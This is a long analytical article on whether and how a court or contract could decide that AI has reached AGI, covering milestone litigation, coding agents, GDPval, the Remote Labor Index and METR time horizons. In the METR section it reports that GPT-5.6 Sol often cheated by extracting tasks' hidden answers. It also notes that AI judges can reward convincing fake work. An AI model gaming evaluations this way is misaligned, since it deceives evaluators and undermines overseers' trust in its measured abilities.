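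After two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. A successful appeal could revive the claims about the trust, but it would not by itself settle whether GPT-4 was AGI.

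### How judges treat disputed milestones

No court has ruled on AGI, but judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, often rule on disputes over milestone payments like the one in the earlier biotechnology example. In a 2009 case, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster said that a deal with such a payment "often converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome".

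The buyer usually controls the product after the sale, so it can make the goal harder to reach. Sellers ask the buyer to promise "commercially reasonable efforts", but that phrase is itself vague. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury, applied it in three 2024 decisions.

In *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson*, the defendant had paid $3.4 billion for Auris, a maker of surgical robots, and promised up to $2.35 billion more if certain milestones were met. Johnson & Johnson had agreed to treat the Auris robot like its own priority devices, but it made the robot compete with one of its own and then combined the two projects. The judge compared this treatment with the company's usual practice and awarded more than $1 billion.

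In *Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion*, the contract held the buyer to the standard of similar drug companies. The judge found that Alexion fell short when it abandoned a drug, and that it owed $130 million for an early clinical-trial milestone it claimed the drug had not reached. But the buyer won in *Himawan v. Cephalon*, where it had stopped developing a drug for one disease after disappointing results. The judge accepted that a reasonable company in its position could have done the same.

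These judges ruled on vague phrases by finding a comparison in the contract and applying it to emails, budgets and expert testimony. AGI contracts would raise similar disputes about manipulation. A company that would gain from reaching AGI could train a system to pass the agreed test, and one that would lose by it could withhold a feature or avoid testing. Contract law has a partial remedy, since a party that wrongly prevents a condition from occurring generally can't rely on the fact that it didn't occur.

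Judges are less willing to replace a precise milestone that turns out badly. One Auris payment depended on the robot getting FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, but the FDA later required a different one. The trial judge held that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued the new route. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision but reversed this part, because the parties could have foreseen the problem and had named only one route. By the same logic, if a contract defined AGI as a score on a benchmark that later proved too easy, a judge would probably still enforce the score.

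The contracts in these cases were vague about how much effort the buyer owed, but they had a clear goal, either a regulator's approval or a clinical trial with stated criteria. In an AGI dispute, the charter definition would make the goal vague. The cases were also slow. The sellers of Auris sued in 2020 and waited more than five years for the Supreme Court's decision.

### When a term is too indefinite to enforce

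American courts generally enforce a term if it is "reasonably certain", meaning it gives them a basis for deciding whether someone broke the contract and what the remedy should be. An ambiguous term can meet this standard. If "most work" could mean most jobs or most wages, for example, a court can hear evidence about which the parties intended. A term is indefinite if the court would have to invent a meaning for it.

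New York's highest court held in *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916) that an architect's promise to give an employee a "fair share" of his profits was too vague to enforce. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), it ruled the same way on a clause that let a shop renew its lease at a rent "to be agreed upon". It added that the clause would have been enforceable if the lease had provided a method for setting the rent or referred to some outside standard.

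A contract can make a vague definition of AGI enforceable by naming who decides whether it has been met. A court can enforce "AGI, as determined by the following three people" without knowing what AGI is, just as it can enforce a sale at a price set by a valuer. The 2019 agreement had this protection because it left the decision to OpenAI's board.

If a court had found the AGI clause indefinite, it would probably have struck out the clause and kept the rest of the agreement, since both companies had performed the agreement for years and spent billions of dollars on it. Microsoft would then have kept its licence regardless of whether OpenAI reached AGI. The clause's vagueness was therefore mainly a risk to OpenAI, which needed the clause to be enforceable.

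### Could a court apply the charter definition?

If a contract used the charter definition without naming a decider, a judge would have to apply it directly. There is a good case that a judge could, because courts already use imaginary standards of comparison. In patent law, for example, an invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art". Expert witnesses describe what that person would have known, and a judge or jury decides. In an AGI case, experts could testify about how a system performed in a sample of occupations, and the companies' drafts and emails could show what they meant by "most".

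The judge would only have to decide which side of the boundary the system was on, not find the exact boundary. GPT-4 would have been an easy case because, by Kwon's description, it did small tasks within jobs but didn't outperform people at the jobs themselves. Musk would have had to rebut that description.

The case against having a court decide is that expert witnesses can help settle disputed facts, but AI researchers disagree about what AGI means. One expert would measure paid work and another would measure memory or learning speed, so a judge who preferred one witness would be choosing a definition. The charter refers only to work, which rules out some definitions but leaves ambiguities, such as whether to count jobs or wages. The drafts and emails might not resolve these if the companies left the wording vague on purpose. Federal judges must also exclude expert testimony that lacks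 a reliable method, and researchers have no accepted method for measuring a system against most of the economy.

A court could probably apply the definition to systems that clearly meet it or clearly don't. For a system such as GPT-6 Astra, which is far ahead of people at some work and unreliable at other work, the result would probably depend on the burden of proof. If OpenAI sued to end a licence because AGI had arrived, it would have to prove that its system more likely than not outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. It would probably lose because there is no agreed way to measure that, but the judgment would mean only that OpenAI had failed to prove its case.

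## Would a coding agent as good as an advanced programmer count as AGI?

Software developers earn about 2 per cent of American wages, so a coding agent as good as an advanced programmer would not do "most economically valuable work" by programming alone. To call it AGI, OpenAI would have had to argue that a system this good at code could also do most other work, or would soon lead to a system that could. In 2025, under the good-faith standard that probably governed the 2019 contract, OpenAI's directors only had to believe that argument honestly and have some sensible basis for it, even if it did not persuade researchers.

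### What the press reported

On 25 June 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that "exceeds the capabilities of an advanced human programmer". OpenAI published no test for such an agent and did not say which programmers it would compare the agent with.

Other outlets made the idea sound more settled. Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* said executives were "in discussions to declare AGI" by shipping the agent, and credited the story to The Information. The Journal's account shows only that executives talked about the possibility, and companies in a hard negotiation discuss many things they never do.

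The Information had reported earlier, in *OpenAI Targets AGI with System That Thinks Like a Pro Engineer*, that OpenAI was working on AI to help senior software engineers with complex tasks. It cited three people who had spoken to OpenAI's leaders, and called the work "a key step" towards AGI in the charter's sense. That is a much weaker claim than calling the work AGI. If both stories were accurate, either OpenAI's executives had become more ambitious or they were considering counting a step towards AGI as AGI itself.

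The phrase "advanced human programmer" could mean a champion at programming contests or a senior engineer at a software company. OpenAI may already have met the contest standard. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* describes a win at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, but adds that human programmers aren't obsolete yet. Contest problems come with a precise statement and a scoring rule, while a senior engineer often has to work out what the problem is.

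### Why code might be enough

Programs can do much of what office workers do at a computer. An agent that writes code can reconcile accounts, draw charts or fill in a thousand forms, and it can build a new tool when no existing one fits. If so, software developers' share of wages understates how much paid work the agent could do, because it would also do parts of an accountant's job and an architect's.

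But writing the program is often the easy part. An agent that can turn any tax rule into code still has to know which rule applies to a client who moved abroad in March, and to ask about the move if the client forgot to mention it. To repair a roof, it would also need a capable robot.

Programming also uses abilities that most skilled work needs. To fix a bug in a large, unfamiliar program, an agent must learn how the parts fit together, guess the cause, devise a test that could prove the guess wrong, and plan a repair that breaks nothing else. A doctor diagnosing an illness does something similar.

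People who are good at one demanding mental task tend to be good at others, which is why psychologists put general intelligence at the top of their hierarchies of ability. An employer can therefore expect a first-rate programmer to learn accounting fairly quickly. This inference is less reliable for machines. Deep Blue played chess at a level that only a very clever person could reach, but it could do nothing else. Language models are far broader than Deep Blue, so their programming skill probably carries over to other work to some extent, but measuring how much requires testing them on that work.

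The most ambitious argument is that a coding agent could be used to build AGI, because much of AI research consists of writing software. A company with an excellent coding agent could use it to build a better system, use that system to build another, and soon have one that could learn any occupation. On this view, once people have built the coding agent, they no longer have to build the rest of AGI by themselves.

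Even if this forecast is right, a system that will lead to AGI is not yet AGI. A drug company can't collect a payment due on regulatory approval just because its trials are going well. The charter definition likewise refers to systems that outperform humans, so a system that would soon produce a more capable successor would not qualify in the meantime.

### Why skill at code might not carry over

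Developers training a model to write code can use the huge number of programs on the internet, and they can check its results automatically. They can give the model a problem, let it try thousands of solutions, run each one against tests and reward those that pass. Doing the same for marketing plans or floor plans would be expensive. Models could therefore become excellent programmers while improving much more slowly at work that only people can judge.

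The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge made a related objection after an OpenAI model solved all 12 problems at a programming contest, which no human team did. Its writer was ready to accept the result as AGI-level coding, but argued that getting better at its strongest skills doesn't make a system AGI if its weakest skills don't improve. An employer who gave such a system a whole job would notice those weaknesses first.

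The training advantage is smaller for a senior engineer's work. The day after its story about the "pro engineer" system, The Information published *Automating Senior Software Engineers Will Take Longer Than OpenAI Says*. It reported that there is plenty of code to train on, but little record of how senior engineers turn a manager's broad idea, such as changing how an app collects user data, into a finished project. It called this a major data problem for OpenAI.

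Senior engineers leave few records of how they turn vague requests into finished work, so matching them is better evidence of generality than winning programming contests. Lawyers, managers and architects also do this kind of work and leave few records of it. An agent that learned the skill in software despite the lack of examples might well learn it elsewhere. Winning contests after practising on millions of automatically checked problems would be much weaker evidence of ability in other professions.

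### How much work is programming?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay for hundreds of occupations. In its figures for May 2024, employers had about 154 million jobs at an average of roughly $68,000 a year, or $10.5 trillion in total. About 1.65 million of those jobs were for software developers, who earned an average of roughly $145,000:

- Share of jobs: 1.65 million ÷ 154 million = 1.1 per cent
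- Share of wages: $239 billion ÷ $10.5 trillion = 2.3 per cent

A wider definition of computer work doesn't bring the total close to "most".

| Work covered | Approximate annual wages | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $239 billion | 2.3% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | $600 billion | 6% |
| 44 mostly digital occupations in OpenAI's GDPval test | $3 trillion | 29% |
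| Half of all wages | $5.2 trillion | 50% |

The GDPval total comes from an OpenAI paper of the same name (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same wage data. The bureau's survey leaves out self-employed people, including freelance programmers, but doubling the developers' share would still leave it under 5 per cent. To reach half of all wages, a system would have to do other work whose total wages are more than 20 times those of developers.

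Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark this way, on shares of GDP or lists of occupations. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where the best models repay their cost, such as software, finance and chip design. They may be right about the revenue, and a system that earned that much in a few fields would be extremely valuable, but the charter's "most" also requires breadth.

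A coding agent would have had a better chance of counting as AGI under the profit test that Microsoft and OpenAI added in 2023. Suppose agents did a fifth of American developers' work, measured by wages, and OpenAI kept half of that value as profit. It would earn about $24 billion a year and reach $100 billion in a little over four years, without any system that could do a nurse's or a lawyer's job. Microsoft would still have had to approve the method behind that forecast.

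### GDPval: work from 44 occupations

GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its charter definition of AGI. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, then chose the highest-earning occupations in those sectors where at least 60 per cent of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

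The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although the models' writing habits sometimes made their work recognisable. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional 47.6 per cent of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. That model's work was better than the professional's in 60 per cent of comparisons and equal in 14 per cent.

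This is the best evidence that skill at code carries over to other work. Models that became good at code also became good at quotations, spreadsheets and reports within a few months. But the scores can't show that skill at code caused the improvement, because developers also train the same models on other kinds of work.

The tasks are also better defined than real work. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model answers once, without asking questions or dealing with colleagues. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Senior engineers face a larger version of this problem when they have to turn a vague idea into a finished project.

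Checking the work also takes up much of the time that a model saves. Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task, while GPT-5 took about four and a half. But an expert then spent 109 minutes reviewing the result. GPT-5's work was good enough 39 per cent of the time, and the expert had to do the task anyway in the other 61 per cent, which adds an average of 246 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11 per cent. Software often avoids much of this review time because automatic tests do part of the checking.

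According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the safety document for GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter found this strange for a launch that welcomed the "AGI era". OpenAI did publish results for other tests of practical work, including AutomationBench. It may have left out GDPval because the model scored poorly, or because expert grading is slow and expensive, taking more than an hour for each comparison. Tech Trenches accepts that the omission doesn't disprove AGI and that a high score wouldn't prove it.

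Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with one another instead of with people. This is probably the test of work from 44 occupations on which Astra ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

A second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 finished projects that clients paid for, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. They include 3D models, animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average and cost about $144,000 in total.

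An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Agents did well on interactive charts that required only code, which Mazeika and colleagues call "a small slice of all remote labor".

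The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from 2026. The centre, a research nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, ran three newer models:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release (Manus) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

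The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent. Fable 5 tops Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which lists no score for Astra.

These newer results test the carry-over argument because the centre ran the models inside two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. It also gave them a tool for operating a screen and mouse, and installed more than 30 professional programs. A capable coding agent with good software still failed about five freelance projects in six. But the best success rate had risen sixfold in less than a year, so the current score is no reason to assume a lasting limit.

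Better models account for only part of the rise. The original tests allowed up to $30 of computing per project, while Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours. The centre also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work before submission.

The choice of projects raises the score in some ways and lowers it in others. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, which makes the index harder than freelance work as a whole. They also left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, which makes it easier. They excluded back-end programming, the code that runs on servers out of the user's sight, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web viewer.

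The centre's attempt to automate the grading shows why other work may lag behind code. It built an AI judge, adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, as anyone who opened it would have seen. Training a system on such a judge's verdicts would teach it to make convincing fakes, whereas a well-designed software test is much harder to pass with fake work.

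The centre also found that models did not fail more often on projects that took people longer. On coding tasks, failure rates usually do rise with the time a task takes people, so researchers can summarise progress as the length of task a model can complete. Current models can finish hours of a digital artist's work in minutes but can't reliably transcribe a piece of music. An agent's ability to handle a week of programming is therefore weak evidence that it can handle an afternoon of other work.

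Results from the research organisation Epoch AI also suggest a gap between doing good work and doing a complete job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the scoring guide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is only one employer and set the standard itself, but its tasks are much closer to research than most paid work is. A system that could do most economically valuable work ought to manage them.

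### The automated coder as a milestone before AGI

Forecasters who expect AI to improve itself quickly still separate excellent coding from AGI. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term "automated coder" for a system that could do all the programming at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its human programmers. This is a higher standard than matching one advanced programmer, yet the group places three more stages between it and superintelligence: a system that can also replace the company's researchers, one far better at AI research than the best of them, and one that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. The last of these is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

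The group makes the distinction because AI research also requires judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean, which its members call research taste. It also requires computing power, which faster programming doesn't supply. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four to write and correct the code, four to run the experiments, and two to choose the experiments and interpret them. If an agent made the programming instantaneous, the project would still take six weeks. Research would go about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large gain but not an immediate leap to AGI. The true figure is uncertain, because a laboratory could gain more by using the agent to design experiments that need less computing power.

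OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes the company as saying in September 2026 that people still "set research priorities and judge results". A laboratory that had fully automated research would not need people for either task. The 3.1 measures how much work the agents do, not how good it is.

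OpenAI's own scale from 2024 also put agents below the top. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the company had shared definitions of five levels with its staff: chatbots, systems that reason, agents, systems that help to invent things, and systems that can do the work of an organisation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* mentions Devin, a product sold as an AI software engineer, when discussing the third level. A better coding agent might reach the fourth level if it made discoveries of its own, but the fifth would require much more than writing code.

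Under the old contract, the time between an automated coder and AGI would have mattered a great deal. If AGI followed within a month, a declaration based on the coding agent would have been only slightly early. If it took two years, Microsoft would have lost about $14 billion of revenue share at the 2026 rate because of a forecast that the research would go as planned.

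## How could one show that an agent matches an advanced programmer?

A convincing test would give an agent and a chosen group of programmers the same work under the same rules, and have someone with no stake in the result compare what they produce. The choice of programmers or work can turn a pass into a fail, so the parties to a contract would have to agree on both. They would also have to agree on how many comparisons to make, because a small test can't distinguish equal ability from a modest gap.

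### Which programmer

Suppose 100 professional programmers attempt the same 50 tasks. The median programmer completes 30, the tenth best completes 40 and the best completes 47. An agent that completes 38 does better than the median programmer but slightly worse than the tenth best. "Advanced" suggests a standard above the median, but OpenAI could have argued for a threshold of 35 tasks and Microsoft for 47.

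The best engineer in a company is an awkward standard because the top score is partly luck. Whoever scored highest would probably score lower in a second round. The parties could name the engineer before the test, but the result would then depend on whether one person has a bad week. The top tenth of a group is a steadier standard, provided the contract defines the group, because the top tenth of all American programmers is easier to match than the top tenth of those at OpenAI.

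Familiarity with the program can matter as much as talent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals average about five years' relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task with little background, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours long might take that expert one hour.

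*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that if METR's human completion times were wrong by as much as programmers typically differ from one another, the task length credited to each model would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model rated at 10 hours could be at 4.3 or 23. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's sample of people is very small and biased towards METR's own peers.

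### Which tasks

Programmers do several kinds of work, some much easier to test than others.

| Work | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a specification | Run the program against hidden tests | The specification has already settled the hard questions |
| Fixing faults | Repair a reported bug without breaking anything else | The tests may miss new damage |
| Design | Experts compare two plans for the same system | Good designs differ, and so do experts |
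| Review | Plant errors in someone's code and count how many the reviewer finds | Planted errors may not resemble real ones |
| Maintenance | Hand over a program for six months and send regular requests | The model may be out of date before the test ends |
| Deciding what to build | Compare the choices with what customers later used | Few results, and luck affects them |

A test that covered only the first two rows would be cheap to run and fairly objective, but it would leave out much of what makes an engineer senior. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that included work requiring more judgement. In one task, models had to decide what to build, on a small scale, by designing new evaluations that METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable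 Tasks* (2026), which relays an article from MIT Technology Review.

The mix of tasks can also decide the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone inside the company had a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A test with nine monitoring tasks for every coding task would give an average of about 74 per cent. Reversing the proportions would give about 30 per cent for the same agent. The parties should therefore fix the mix in advance, preferably by recording how a group of advanced programmers spends its time.

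### Tools and human help

METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools. That is sensible, but advanced programmers now use coding agents themselves. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent. If a test doesn't let people use coding agents, it compares the agent with programmers working in an unusual way. If it does, the agent has to match a person using a similar agent.

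An agent's success may depend on human help that is easy to overlook, such as someone breaking the project into neat pieces, answering the agent's questions or restarting it when it gets stuck. The parties could allow the agent the same help as a new employee, such as one conversation with the client, and count any further help as a failure. They also need to agree on one harness, since a different one can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. METR tries several harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the main test with the one it chose. This gives the agent a fair chance without tuning it to the test questions.

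### Who judges the work

Automatic tests are easy to run and repeat, but they check only what their author thought to check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Experts can compare two solutions without knowing which is the agent's, as they did in GDPval. They can also notice code that works but that nobody could maintain. To make the agent's style harder to recognise, the organisers can remove comments and format both solutions with the same program. Two or more experts should judge each pair, because a single expert's preferences could be mistaken for a difference in quality.

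Use in production is the most realistic test and the slowest. A company can see whether its engineers accepted the agent's work and whether it still ran properly months later. These results look much less impressive than test scores. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, agents can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's tests give about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If insiders work ten times as fast as METR's testers, four hours becomes 24 minutes, so the choice of people used to time the tasks may account for much of the gap. Naam argues that it can't account for all of it, because estimates for newer models are 33 times the OpenAI figure.

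Production data has a weakness as evidence in a contract dispute, however, because the developer usually collects it. OpenAI, for example, estimated its own agents' success, and it would have had a financial interest in that estimate in a dispute over AGI.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 70 per cent on a benchmark means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) addresses this problem by introducing the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. A two-hour horizon at a 50 per cent success rate means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes those people two hours. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than they are.

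METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. People attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The ordinary average would be five, so the geometric mean gives less influence to one slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task.
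2. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and computation.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. METR finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve is a logistic function:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t / h)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6, which means that the odds of failure rise about 1.8 times with each doubling. For an agent with a horizon of eight hours, this gives:

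| Time the task takes people | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The same agent's 80 per cent horizon is about 1.6 hours, a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. An employer who needs work done correctly four times out of five would care about the lower figure. If the curve held for very short tasks, the 99 per cent horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

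An agent may reliably complete some tasks near its 50 per cent horizon and reliably fail others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance would get far more value from the agent than one would expect from its average success rate.

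The formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and re-estimates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

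### Why a long horizon is not parity

An agent with an 8-hour horizon completes 8-hour tasks half the time, but the horizon doesn't measure how often programmers complete them. METR's human testers also fail some tasks, and its method leaves their failed attempts out of the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If three out of five people fail a task, it is harder than the other two people's times suggest, so an agent that solves it deserves more credit.

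*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people directly, by plotting success rate against task length for both and finding the length at which the two curves cross. If people complete 70 per cent of 8-hour tasks and the agent completes 50 per cent, the agent is behind at that length, though it may be ahead on 1-hour tasks. On this measure, the longest task length at which models beat people doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

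This is closer to what a parity clause needs, because it compares an agent with people rather than with a fixed pass rate. But the human curve is less certain than the agent's, because people are expensive to test and a paid tester who gives up on a dull task after six hours might have finished it as an employee.

### METR's latest values and the 16-hour limit

The 50 per cent horizons below come from METR. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for the first four.

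| Model | Date of release or measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to more than 270 hours; not robust |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent's success falls below half, METR needs plenty of tasks long enough that the agent usually fails them. METR (2026) had increased the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people 8 hours or more. It had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

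Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to this limit. It solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for its time horizon (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) ran from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected older ones less.

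GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it often cheated, for instance by extracting a task's hidden answers. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded them, its estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

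METR has since relied less on this set of tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five selected tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer to finish, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Experts can estimate how long a project would take, but when it takes a month, paying enough people to attempt it, including those who fail, is very expensive.

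If a contract had set the threshold at a 40-hour horizon on the January tasks, the parties would have been relying on a number that METR itself would not defend. Extending the earlier trend would not have given them a reliable number either. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the same data, and all four match the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

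### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose experts compare an agent's work with an advanced programmer's on 100 tasks and prefer the agent's on 55. The observed rate is 55 per cent, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 100, the margin is almost 10 points, so the interval runs from about 45 to 65 per cent. It includes 50 per cent, so the agent could be equal or even slightly worse. With 550 preferences in 1,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to about 52 to 58 per cent, which is good evidence that the agent is better at this set of tasks.

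The idea reported in 2025 was an agent that *exceeds* an advanced programmer, and showing that takes different evidence from showing that it *matches* one. The whole confidence interval would have to lie above 50 per cent, which takes about 380 comparisons at an observed rate of 55 per cent.

To show that an agent matches a programmer, the parties first have to decide how large a shortfall they would still call a match. If they accept 5 points, the whole confidence interval must lie above 45 per cent. An agent preferred in exactly half of its comparisons would need about 385 of them to pass. An interval that merely includes 50 per cent isn't enough, because an agent preferred in 45 comparisons out of 100 has an interval of about 35 to 55 per cent, and many worse agents would also have intervals that include 50 if the test were small enough.

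A large test is expensive. If each task takes a programmer one day, 1,000 tasks take about four working years, before anyone reviews the results. Testers may save money by taking 100 tasks from each of ten programs, or by using the same three programmers throughout. The formula would then make the result look more certain than it is, because it treats every comparison as independent. For example, an agent that happens to suit one of the ten programs could win up to 100 comparisons for that one reason.

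### Small errors on long tasks

Even a large test of short tasks can miss a difference that matters on long ones. Suppose an agent gets 97 per cent of steps right, and a project has 20 steps that each depend on the one before. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent's chance of finishing the project is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. For a programmer who gets 99.5 per cent of steps right, the chance is about 90 per cent.

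| Dependent steps | Agent, 97% per step | Programmer, 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 54% | 90% |
| 100 | 5% | 61% |

A gap of two and a half percentage points in the success rate on single steps becomes 56 points over 100 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a similar idea, in which an agent's success rate halves each time a task grows by a fixed length. The agent in the example has a half-life of about 23 steps.

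Mistakes do less damage in real projects because agents and people can notice and fix them, and because some are harmless. If the agent caught and fixed half of its errors, its effective success rate would rise to 98.5 per cent a step, and it would finish 20 steps about 74 per cent of the time. Recovering from mistakes is part of a programmer's skill, and a test made of short, separate tasks hardly measures it. A fair parity test therefore needs some long projects, even if only a few are practical.

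### Equal time or equal cost

The parties could allow the agent and the programmer the same working time or the same budget. These two rules can give opposite results, because a company can run many copies of an agent at once.

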